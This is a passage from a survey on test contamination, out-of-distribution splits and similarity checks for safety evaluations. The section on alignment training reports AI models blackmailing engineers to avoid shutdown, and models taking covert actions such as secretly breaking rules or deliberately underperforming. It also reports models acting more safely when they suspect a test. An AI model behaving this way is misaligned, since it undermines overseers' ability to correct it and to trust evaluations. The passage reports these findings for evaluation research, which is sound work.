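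|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 | 69.4 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 | 73.6 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 | 77.6 | 63.3 | 74.7 |

Contamination raised both seen and unseen scores by 10 to 17 points, and all six differences were statistically significant. But after five passes, only Qwen3.5 showed a significant gain on seen items, and Olmo 3 showed none on either half. The effect therefore depends on how often the model trains on the duplicates as well as on how many there are.

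The researchers chose four duplicates per test item to match the rate they had found for MBPP. In random samples of 100 texts from the top 0.1% by similarity, an average of 40 were duplicates. Since 40% of 0.1% is 0.04%, they concluded that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate a given test item.

At that rate, 350 million texts would contain 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP task. But an appendix to the same study gives a figure of "tens to one hundred" across the whole dataset, which is at least 1,400 times smaller.

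The appendix may count only the pairs that the judge confirmed. Its "a few" duplicates per CodeForces problem fits the 1,150 confirmed pairs, which average about 2.5 for each of the 468 problems. The judge read at most 500 texts per test item, so a count of confirmed pairs could not come near 140,000. The higher figure may itself be too high. If the average of 40 gave each dataset equal weight, it would greatly overstate the rate in the whole corpus, because nearly all of the 350 million texts come from pretraining, while the three fine-tuning sets are small and contain many programming exercises.

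If the total in the appendix is correct, 10,000 random texts from the corpus would contain about 0.003 duplicates of a given item instead of four. A fine-tuning set rich in programming exercises could still have a rate close to the experiment's. The results show that 500 reworded items among 10,000 examples can raise a score, but the two estimates are too far apart to say how often real training data contains that many.

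## Building out-of-distribution splits

A test item can pass decontamination even if the model was trained on thousands of items of the same kind. An out-of-distribution (OOD) split guards against this by reserving a whole kind of item for the test. Researchers often use embeddings to define these kinds.

### Holding out whole clusters

Splitting a dataset at random usually puts similar items in both training and test sets. Suppose a dataset consists of groups of ten near-variants, and a random tenth of the items go into the test set. A test item has no variant in the training set only if the other nine also land in the test set, the chance of which is about one in a billion. To avoid this overlap, researchers embed the items, cluster the embeddings and assign each whole cluster to either the training or the test set.

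*Bridging Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification Through Expert-Informed Adaptation* (2025) applies the method to photographs of moths. The researchers embed the photographs with an image-recognition network and cluster each class of moth separately. A class with N photographs gets √N clusters, with a minimum of five. They then add the clusters to the test set in random order until it is large enough. A class with 400 photographs has 20 clusters of about 20 photographs each, so a 10% test set takes about two of them. Every class still appears in training, so the split tests a model on unfamiliar-looking photographs of moth classes it has trained on.

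Random assignment gives a fairly typical set of clusters, but some researchers deliberately choose outliers. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025), which tests a way of adapting language models to individual users, reserves unusual users for the OOD test. The researchers score each cluster of users by its distance from other clusters, divided by one plus the number of users in it. The highest-scoring clusters go to the test whole if they fit. Cluster sizes can vary much more than distances, so this rule may favour small clusters over distant ones. In a hypothetical example, a cluster of nine users at a distance of 0.3 scores 0.03, while a cluster of 99 users at a distance of 0.9 scores 0.009.

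*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) treats distance as a scale. It sorts about 44,785 mathematics problems into three clusters, trains on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster, and tests at different distances to see how performance changes further from the training data. The resulting curve is hard to interpret because embedding distance is a poor guide to method. If accuracy stays level as distance grows, that could mean that the model has generalised or that the distant problems needed nothing new.

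### Debate questions on held-out topics

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues describe a cluster split in unusual detail in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They fine-tuned Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, to write statements that a small group of people with different opinions could all accept. To test it on unfamiliar topics, they split 2,922 questions about British politics by cluster.

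1. Delete phrases that many questions share, such as "should the government" and "the UK", so that they don't influence the clusters.
2. Embed each question as a list of 512 numbers with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose embedder.
3. Run k-means with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 300 clusters, from 100 random starting points each time, and compare the results by silhouette score.
4. Move random clusters into the OOD set until it has at least 300 questions. Make 1,000 such splits and keep the one in which the clusters are about equally far apart on both sides.

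The silhouette score of an item is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other items in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and well separated. The average score levelled off at 125 clusters according to the paper's appendix, although its main text gives 110.

The final OOD set had 302 questions on 14 topics. Of the rest, 2,320 went into training and 300 into a second test on familiar topics. One cluster contained 25 questions about food taxes, including "Should there be a tax on junk food?" and "Should we remove all tax on food and groceries?" These questions propose opposite policies, so the clusters evidently group questions by topic rather than political position. This suits the experiment because the researchers wanted to hold out topics.

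Participants rated the model's statements alongside opinions written by other members of their group. The table shows how often they preferred the model's.

| Comparison | Familiar topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average opinion | 78% | 76% |
| Best statement against best opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the second row are 61% to 69% and 56% to 63%. They overlap slightly, so chance could explain some or all of the drop. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the model generalised without apparent loss.

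The held-out questions were also less divisive. At least one group member disagreed with the others on 37.1% of them, compared with 50.6% of the familiar ones. Some of this difference may come from group size, since the main evaluation used groups of five for familiar topics and groups of four for held-out ones. The difference in divisiveness probably had little effect on the result. The model's best statement won 66% of the time on divisive questions and 63% on the others, so a 13.5-point difference in divisiveness would change the win rate by less than half a percentage point. Still, it shows that choosing 14 topics at random can produce a split that differs in more than topic.

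Chinchilla could already write about the held-out topics before fine-tuning, because the researchers had used the pretrained model to generate all 2,922 questions, prompting it with examples from a set of 152 handwritten ones. The fine-tuned model also received the group's opinions in its prompt and could draw its arguments from them. The experiment therefore tests whether skill at writing consensus statements carries over to topics outside the fine-tuning data, and it seems to.

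### Splits made from a model's own hidden states

The splits so far use an embedder that was not trained for the task. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) took their embeddings from a model already trained for the task, hate speech detection. They used 22,317 Reddit comments labelled as hateful or not, and HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab labelled as hateful, offensive or normal.

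They fine-tuned a language model on each dataset and took its final-layer representation of every post, in some versions compressed to as few as 10 numbers. They grouped the representations with k-means, trying between 3 and 50 clusters, and then put 10% of the posts in a test set. Each label had to make up the same share of the training and test sets, because otherwise a lower score might only reflect a change in the mix of labels.

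The researchers tried two ways of choosing clusters for the test set. Subset-Sum-Split looks for any combination of clusters with the right number of posts in each class. If the test set needs 20 hateful posts and 80 others, a cluster with 12 hateful posts and 50 others and a cluster with 8 and 30 fit exactly, however far apart they are. Closest-Split starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and adds its nearest neighbours, so the test set covers a single region that is poorly represented in training. Both methods add individual posts at the end if the totals don't match.

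Züfle and colleagues measured performance on Reddit by the F1 score for hateful comments, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 (no hateful comments correctly identified) to 100 (perfect). Four models scored about 82 on random splits but mostly between 0 and 25 on Closest-Split. On HateXplain, average F1 scores across the three labels were 60 to 66 on random splits and about 36 points lower on Closest-Split, at or below the level of random guessing. Subset-Sum-Split also lowered scores, but by amounts that varied widely with the random starting point of the clustering.

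A low score could also mean that the training set was too poor for a model to learn the task. To rule this out, Züfle and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the data at the start and tested the HateXplain models on it. Models trained on Closest-Split did about as well on this data as models trained on a random split. The splits were also hard for models other than the one that had produced the clusters, though slightly less so.

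In a third check, the researchers clustered the Reddit comments using a pretrained model's representations, without fine-tuning the model first, and the resulting splits were much less challenging. Distance in a general embedding space therefore didn't predict where these classifiers would fail.

Closest-Split may select for difficulty as much as for novelty, because fine-tuning rearranges the embedding space according to the labels. The model that produced the clusters had already trained on the posts that later became the test set. In a HateXplain split made with RoBERTa, the test posts formed a region of mixed labels between the normal and hateful regions. RoBERTa's F1 score on this test set was 47 for hateful posts, 38 for normal ones and 12 for offensive ones, whose main region was further away. A post may fall in such a mixed region because it is borderline, even if the training set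 contains similar posts. Züfle and colleagues describe their splits as close to a worst case and advise against using them to estimate real-world performance.

They also looked for a readable property that would explain the drops. The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the loss in F1 on Closest-Split. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

| Property of the split | Reddit | HateXplain |
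|---|---|---|
| Shared words between training and test | 0.24 | −0.51* |
| Length of test posts | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Rare words in the test | 0.13 | 0.44* |
| Categories of hate keywords under-represented in training | 0.47* | 0.32* |
| Targeted communities under-represented in training | not available | 0.21 |
| Difference in source (Twitter or Gab) | not available | 0.05 |

The strongest correlation, −0.51, accounts for about 26% of the variation in HateXplain. On Reddit, shared words had no significant effect. Züfle and colleagues conclude that no surface property clearly explains the drops in both datasets. This is mostly right, although under-represented keywords had a modest but significant correlation in both. The calculation included three random splits with a drop of zero, which may have strengthened some of the correlations. The lack of an explanation is a drawback for evaluators,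 because the split exposes a weakness without showing which posts a developer should collect to fix it.

### Choosing whole datasets by distance

An evaluator can also leave existing datasets intact and use distance to choose which ones to test on. Yuan and colleagues did this in BOSS (2023), a benchmark of OOD performance in language tasks. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists 20 datasets in BOSS, covering five tasks, including sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection. Each task has one training dataset and three OOD test datasets. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), Yuan and colleagues looked for test datasets that had low similarity to the training dataset under the SimCSE embedder and on which a model trained on that dataset performed markedly worse. For sentiment, the training data are Amazon reviews, and the test datasets are DynaSent, SST-5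 and SemEval.

*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) specifies that the similarity is between centroids, the average embeddings of whole datasets. This similarity can be low even when every test item has an exact match in the training data. Suppose that 90% of the training items have the embedding (1, 0) and 10% have (0, 1), while every test item has (0, 1). The training centroid is (0.9, 0.1), and its cosine similarity to the test centroid is only 0.11. Nearest-neighbour similarity would reveal the overlap, because it would be 1 for every test item.

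Yuan and colleagues selected the datasets in BOSS partly by requiring a drop in performance. This makes the benchmark challenging, but it also means that large drops on BOSS aren't independent evidence that dissimilar data are harder. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that scores on familiar and OOD data are positively correlated on BOSS.

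Distance from the training data doesn't always make an item harder. Kambhatla and colleagues divided the test items in eleven language datasets according to whether the nearest training item had the same label. Within each group, they compared the 30% of items least similar to the training data with the 30% most similar. The table gives the accuracy of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model.

| Dataset | Same label, least similar | Same label, most similar | Different label, least similar | Different label, most similar |
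|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (whether one text follows from another) | 63.5 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) | 90.5 | 92.8 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| AG News (news topics) | 98.2 | 98.5 | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 95.7 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

Greater similarity went with slightly higher accuracy when the labels matched, but with lower accuracy on three of the four datasets when they didn't, by 11 points on ANLI. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that the model generalises too readily from the nearest example. The "subsequence" version of the MBPP exercise can mislead a model in a similar way, because its wording suggests the wrong algorithm. A test set of only distant items would leave out such cases.

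If the data come from several known sources, an evaluator can hold out a source without using distance. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trains small classifiers, called probes, to predict a language learner's proficiency from a language model's representation of their writing. Learners often answer exam prompts that differ by level, so a probe may learn to recognise topics instead of proficiency. The researchers therefore hold out each of nine collections in turn. A probe can still learn to rely on topics in training, but it then loses accuracy on a collection with different prompts. Removing only the essays closest to each test essay from training would leave many others that answer the same prompt.

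### Removing the nearest images from CLIP's training data

Two studies of CLIP show how much it can matter whether a split removes near neighbours or a whole source or style. CLIP scores well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 sketches of the objects in ImageNet, and on ImageNet-R, which contains other artistic renditions. Both tests were OOD for earlier models, which were trained almost entirely on ImageNet's photographs, but the web images CLIP trained on include many drawings.

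In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first measured the overlap between training and test images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to their closest LAION image, correctly classifying 35% of those with a similarity of about 0.38 and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1.

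That correlation alone doesn't show that similar images cause higher accuracy, since sketches of common objects may be both easier and better represented on the web. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP after removing 50, 100 or 150 million images from a version of LAION deduplicated to about 200 million with SemDeDup. Removing the images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on it much faster than removing random images. When they removed the 100 million images least similar to ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy on it rose from 48.6% to 50.2%.

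To check whether the images most similar to the tests were simply better images overall, the researchers tested the same models on two sets of digit images that look nothing like ImageNet. The pattern reversed in several cases, which suggests that the removed images were useful for ImageNet-like tests in particular. Nearest-neighbour similarity therefore carries information about what helps a model on a test.

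In the main experiment, the researchers removed far fewer images, aiming to make LAION no more similar to the tests than ImageNet is. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. For example, if a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.55 to its nearest ImageNet photograph, they would remove every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch was above 0.55. The cut-off therefore differs between test images, and the researchers did not have to choose a single value.

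They added ImageNet's own training images to LAION and trained CLIP from scratch on each version. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned for all six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

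Pruning the training data for all six tests lowered CLIP's ImageNet-Sketch score by six points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a model with similar accuracy on photographs, but trained only on ImageNet, would score about 14% on the sketches. The unpruned CLIP scored 36 points higher than that, so the removed images account for roughly a sixth of its advantage. The researchers concluded that high similarity between training and test images doesn't explain most of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns more general features from its large and varied data.

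The method equalises only the similarity of the closest match to each test image and does not limit how many training images lie just below the cut-off. The researchers counted the images with at least 90% of the similarity needed for removal. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION set still had 8.9 million of them, 68 times as many as ImageNet's 131,000, although the two training sets had the same nearest-neighbour similarity to the test set.

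The choice of embedder is a smaller concern. When the researchers recomputed the similarities between ImageNet's training set and the test sets with a larger CLIP model, the new values had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with the originals. But both embedders were CLIP models, so they could miss the same features of the images.

The researchers acknowledge the paper's most important limitation, which is that pruning does not remove a whole style. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, pruning removes sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and other objects. To remove all sketches, the researchers would have needed a near-perfect style classifier, and they were unsure where to draw its boundary in cases such as tattoos and small drawings on photographed objects. They explicitly did not claim to measure how well CLIP handles a style it has never seen.

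### Removing a whole style

To build such a classifier, the follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), used 19,000 LAION images labelled as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep their fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions such as drawings and paintings have flat or simplified texture. One person labelled them at 750 to 1,000 images an hour, which works out at 19 to 25 hours. When two others relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority label agreed with the original for 93%.

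The researchers then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and applied them to the set that the first study had pruned for all six tests. At a strict setting, 6.4% of the remaining images (about 12 million) were renditions. At the default setting, 11.8% (about 22 million) were. Compared with the same estimates for LAION before pruning, these counts show that the first study had removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the renditions.

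They also tried classifying images by embedding distance alone, assigning each image to the style with the nearest average CLIP embedding. When both were set to 98% precision on validation images, this method found an average of 15% of the natural images across the test sets, and a fine-tuned version of the same CLIP model found 43%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the figures were 2% and 36%. CLIP's embeddings contain information about style, but the distance between them also reflects the objects shown, so it separates styles poorly without further training.

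For the retraining, the researchers kept only images that the strict classifier accepted as natural, which left 57 million. They compared this set with a random sample of LAION and two mixtures in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images, all of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the tests. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five tests of natural images and seven of renditions.

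| Training data (57 million images) | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests | Renditions, original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 | 22.0 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6 | 42.1 | 41.5 |

Accuracy on renditions fell from 39.6% to 17.8% when the training set contained none. Dataset size can't explain the drop, because all four sets are equally large. The model trained without renditions wasn't worse in general either, since it scored highest on the cleaned natural tests. The mixtures allow a cleaner comparison than the random sample, which also contains ambiguous images. With training sets of 4 to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as their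 counterparts trained on random samples. The researchers therefore expect the result to hold for larger datasets, although they haven't tested it at the size of LAION-400M.

The remaining 17.8% is well above chance for tests with hundreds of classes, so some knowledge carries over from photographs to drawings. Some of that accuracy may come from renditions the classifier missed, since at 98% precision, up to about a million of the 57 million images could be ambiguous or renditions. The researchers also didn't control which objects appear in each set, so a few classes may be rarer among the natural images than in the random sample.

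### Item overlap and domain overlap

The two studies used different training sizes and different averages, so their accuracy drops can't be compared directly, but their narrower findings are compatible. The closest matches to the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on drawings, and other drawings in the training data explain much more of it. The first paper's broader explanation, that training on varied data gives CLIP features that carry over to other styles, now looks much weaker. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say in the follow-up that their new work directly challenges their earlier conclusion.

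Training data can contain near neighbours of the test items (sample contamination) or other items from the test's domain (domain contamination). For example, a model can learn what a dog looks like from photographs and how line drawings work from sketches of cats, then combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. Removing near neighbours of the test items from the training data takes out the sketches of dogs but leaves the sketches of cats. A nearest-neighbour search can therefore support a claim that the test items are new to the model, but not that their domain is.

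Language data has the same gap. In the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, Olmo 3 also improved on the MuSR mysteries left out of its fine-tuning. Decontamination would not remove those mysteries, but the model had been trained on their format. Safety datasets that developers split by prompt can have the same problem.

Removing most of a domain from the training data may not be enough to make it out-of-distribution. In the follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues gradually added renditions to fixed sets of photographs. Adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy on rendition tests more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Models that started with more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same score. A small number of leftover images from the removed domain can therefore matter more in a large training set than in a small one.

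Domains also overlap. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on varied images while leaving out one domain at a time, and tested it on objects it hadn't seen in that domain. Accuracy was 33.8% on paintings, 30.1% on sketches, 27.4% on clip art, 13.6% on infographics and 4.8% on quick doodles. Sketches were the most useful training domain for recognising clip art, and vice versa. A score on held-out sketches therefore depends partly on whether the training data contain clip art.

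## Checking that safety tests are held out

Developers use held-out safety tests to check whether a model behaves safely on prompts that were not in its safety training. Several safety papers from 2026 use nearest-neighbour similarity as evidence that their tests are new. As with CLIP's sketches, this check can find no close match for individual test items even when the training data covers much of their domain.

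### Three overlap checks

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail for AI agents similar to Mou and colleagues' guardrail and tested it partly on the same test data. *TAP* (Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to choose whether to answer a request, wait for more context, ask for clarification or refuse. All three papers compare test items with their nearest training items.

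| | Mou and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Preeti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
| Text embedded | User request, tool descriptions, or both | The same three | Prompt |
| Main level | Below 0.90 means no leakage | Above 0.90 means that a tool overlaps | Below 0.65 means weak or no overlap |
| Claim | The split has no leakage | Near-duplicate requests are unlikely to explain the results | Near-duplicates alone are unlikely to explain the results |

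The 0.65 in the last column marks the lower edge of a band called "partial overlap". It can't be read as a stricter version of 0.90, because the two values come from different embedders and the embedded texts differ. On Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks, the average similarity between a test request and its nearest training request is between 0.64 and 0.74. Many of those requests would count as partial overlaps under the 0.65 rule, but this wouldn't show that they are more contaminated than the prompts in *TAP*.

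Whether a split meets its own similarity limit can also depend on which text is embedded. When Mou and colleagues embedded only the user requests, 98.52% of the 1,220 test steps from AgentDojo had a similarity below 0.90 to the AgentAlign training data, so about 18 steps reached 0.90 or more. With tool descriptions added, every step fell below 0.90. The 18 steps probably share one request, because the maximum and the 99th percentile are both 0.920. AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, so a percentile over its steps counts many requests several times.

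As further evidence of a clean split, Mou and colleagues compare the test set's similarity to the training set with the similarity among training steps. Repetition weakens this comparison too. The 1,520 training steps from Agent Security Bench cover 15 ordinary user tasks, five in each of three domains. Steps from the same task naturally have very similar embeddings, so almost any other test set would look distant by comparison.

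Preeti and colleagues compared 144 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, with 2,851 training prompts. For 113 of them, no training prompt had an embedding similarity of 0.65 or above. The similarity to the nearest training prompt was between 0.65 and 0.80 for 27 prompts, between 0.80 and 0.90 for two, and above 0.90 for the last two. Each of those last two asked for a passage from a novel, and its nearest training prompt made the same request for another book in the same series. The requested texts differ, but a model that has learned to refuse one request has probably learned to refuse the other.

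Another experiment in the paper shows that the low similarities are weak evidence that the held-out requests were new to the models. Models trained on 256 HarmBench requests refused 99% to 100% of the 144 held-out requests when training gave enough weight to unsafe prompts. Preeti and colleagues then replaced the HarmBench requests in training with about 500 prompts from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. One model trained this way refused 3.1% of the 400 HarmBench requests, and another refused none.

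The paper concludes that the near-perfect scores depended on transfer within the benchmark, since both parts of HarmBench cover the same seven categories of harm. The corpus in the embedding check included the 256 requests, so at least 113 of the 144 test prompts had no neighbour among those requests with a similarity of 0.65 or above. The models still seem to have relied on the requests. In a later experiment, a larger and more varied training set removed this dependence, so it isn't a fixed property of the benchmark.

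The check also covered only one of the tests. XSTest contains safe requests that sound dangerous and unsafe requests that resemble them. The paper describes it as unseen in training. But when one experiment removes XSTest training prompts from the mix, refusals of the unsafe requests fall from 100% to 89%. Some related material, perhaps the safe half, seems to have been in the training data.

### Retraining without the overlapping tools

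Zheng and colleagues also test whether the overlap they found affects scores, which the other two papers don't do. They used language models to generate 3,000 training examples for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The table compares the 3,000 fine-tuning examples with five benchmarks. The first two are test sets that Mou and colleagues built from AgentDojo and AgentHarm.

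| Benchmark | Mean similarity, requests | Mean similarity, tools | Requests below 0.80 | Tools below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 0.65 | 0.87 | 96.5% | 1.1% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 0.69 | 0.87 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| ATBench | 0.74 | 0.88 | 77.3% | 1.1% |
| R-Judge | 0.66 | 0.86 | 97.0% | 16.4% |
| ASSE-Security | 0.64 | 0.73 | 97.8% | 77.9% |

The requests look new, with at least 99.7% below a similarity of 0.90 on every benchmark. The tool descriptions are much closer. This may be harmless, because two tools that send email will have similar descriptions whoever writes them. It could also mean the guardrail has learned which of the benchmark's tools tend to appear in unsafe examples. Zheng and colleagues point out that similarity alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

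They therefore removed every fine-tuning example that contained a tool whose description had a similarity above 0.90 to any benchmark tool, which left 2,814 of the 3,000 examples. They trained one model on the full set and one on the filtered set, from the same starting model and with the same settings, and tested both on four of the benchmarks. The table gives their F1 scores, along with the starting model's score from the main comparison.

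| Benchmark | Starting model | All 3,000 examples | 2,814 examples | Change after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 72.6 | 86.8 | 91.0 | +4.2 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 65.9 | 78.2 | 74.6 | −3.6 |
| ATBench | 32.3 | 69.9 | 68.3 | −1.6 |
| R-Judge | 72.9 | 88.5 | 90.6 | +2.1 |
| Average | 60.9 | 80.9 | 81.1 | +0.2 |

Fine-tuning raised the average by 20 points, and the gain persisted after filtering. This is good evidence that the removed examples did not cause most of it. Zheng and colleagues similarly write that overlap in tools is unlikely to be the main explanation.

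The result is much weaker evidence about small effects. On TS-Bench-Harm, filtering removed 3.6 of the 12.3 points gained, or 29%. That reduction could be due to losing helpful overlap or to chance. Training runs vary with the order of the examples and other random choices, and one run per condition isn't enough to measure that variation.

If scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8. Chance would then produce a gap of 3.6 points or more about one time in five. With five runs per condition, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 200.

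Zheng and colleagues repeated their main tests three times, with standard deviations below one point. But they tested the same trained models each time, so the repeats measure variation in testing but not in training. Another useful control would be a model trained without 186 randomly chosen examples, because removing any examples changes the mix of training data.

The filter also leaves in tools with a similarity of 0.89. It applies only to fine-tuning, but the final guardrail also trained on the 4,000 reinforcement-learning examples. The experiment also leaves out ASSE-Security.

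A test from an independent source avoids some of these problems. After training their guardrail, Zheng and colleagues took 100 records of agents at work from an Nvidia dataset, half of which involved unsafe actions, and inspected each by hand. The final guardrail classified 82% correctly, compared with 56% for Mou and colleagues' guardrail, which had scored 91.7% on TS-Bench-Dojo. The older guardrail was at a disadvantage because it was designed to judge single steps, not complete records. Still, its score was close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though its original test data had passed an overlap check.

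### Prompts that give away the label

Keeping every test prompt out of training doesn't stop a model from using the topic of a prompt to guess the right label. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured this with BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two sets of responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. Kadadekar put all responses to a prompt on the same side of the train-test split, so no test prompt appeared in training.

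Kadadekar next embedded only the prompts, without the responses, and averaged the training embeddings separately for prompts with safe responses and prompts with unsafe ones. A test item's score was its similarity to the safe average minus its similarity to the unsafe average. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random safe item scores higher than a random unsafe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The ranges cover four embedders.

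| Dataset | Split by prompt | Prompts also matched |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.679–0.731 | 0.522–0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.741–0.831 | 0.500 |

These scores predict whether a response is safe without using the response itself, because some topics attract more unsafe responses than others. Suppose a dataset has two topics of equal size, and 80% of responses are unsafe on the first and 20% on the second. Given a random pair of one safe and one unsafe response, a score based only on the topic ranks them correctly 64% of the time and ties 32% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.80, even if no prompt appears on both sides of the split.

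Matching removes most of this advantage. For BeaverTails, Kadadekar kept only prompts with both safe and unsafe responses. Prompts can still differ in how many of each they have, which probably explains the small remaining signal. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the matched data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A prompt-only score is the same for both responses, so its AUC is exactly 0.500.

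A third dataset, Aegis 2.0, has labels from a jury of language models, and Kadadekar did not match its prompts. Prompt-only scores on it reached 0.621 to 0.649, so some of the apparent success of other methods on Aegis may come from the prompts. The same could be true of any safety classifier whose developers report only that its test prompts are new. Running the classifier on prompts alone would check for this with little extra work.

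The study also shows that closeness to safe examples doesn't mean a response is safe. Kadadekar averaged the embeddings of safe training responses and scored each test response by its similarity to that average. On the matched data, AUC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545. On PKU-SafeRLHF, response length alone gave an AUC of 0.595, higher than the similarity score with any of the four embedders.

The average safe response and the average unsafe one point in nearly the same direction, because responses to the same prompts share a topic. If μₛ and μᵤ are the two averages, the expected score of a safe response minus that of an unsafe one is

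$$\Delta=\frac{\mu_s\cdot\mu_s-\mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|}$$

Unsafe responses can be more similar to the safe average, on average, than safe responses are. For example, if the safe average is (0.6, 0.1) and the unsafe average is (0.8, −0.1), the dot product of the safe average with itself is 0.37, but its dot product with the unsafe average is 0.47. Scoring along the difference between the averages, μₛ − μᵤ, avoids this problem and raised AUC to between 0.588 and 0.738, but it needs examples of unsafe responses.

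### Alignment training and distant tests

Alignment training aims to change behaviour across many situations, so a test that closely resembles the training cases gives little evidence of whether it worked. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up an earlier Anthropic study in which models from several developers faced fictional ethical dilemmas and sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown.

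Kutasov and colleagues compared training older Claude models on cases similar to a safety test with training them on less similar material. Training on the similar cases improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour, so a developer who used only the test would have overestimated the benefit. The audits served the same purpose as a control benchmark does for a coding or reasoning test.

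Some of the more distant material showed the model advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. Training on these examples reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. The more distant material improved behaviour more broadly than the close cases did.

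The argument for calling the test out-of-distribution is that it puts the model in a different situation. In the advice examples, a person has to make the choice and the model comments on it, whereas in the test the model has to act. An embedder might still place the two close together, because both discuss ethical dilemmas and the difference in role may be expressed in only a few words. A similarity cut-off could then reject a test that is new in the respect that matters here.

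OpenAI and Apollo Research also used differences between tasks in their 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from written principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then used 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that they classed as out-of-distribution. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% after it.

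Such a large drop across many environments is better evidence of broad change than a drop on reworded training cases. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. A scenario can be new in its task, setting and wording and still be recognisable as a safety test. The 0.4% may therefore underestimate how often the model would act covertly when it didn't suspect a test. Distance from the training scenarios wouldn't reveal this effect, so the researchers examined it separately.

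### Diverse wording and diverse failures

Evaluators also want a set of test prompts to cover many kinds of failure. A common way to measure diversity is the average embedding distance between all pairs of prompts in the set:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

where n is the number of prompts. D is 0 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and rises as they spread out. The Vendi score, another measure, turns the same similarities into an effective number of different items. Two prompts count as 2 if their similarity is 0, as 1 if it is 1, and as about 1.75 if it is 0.5.

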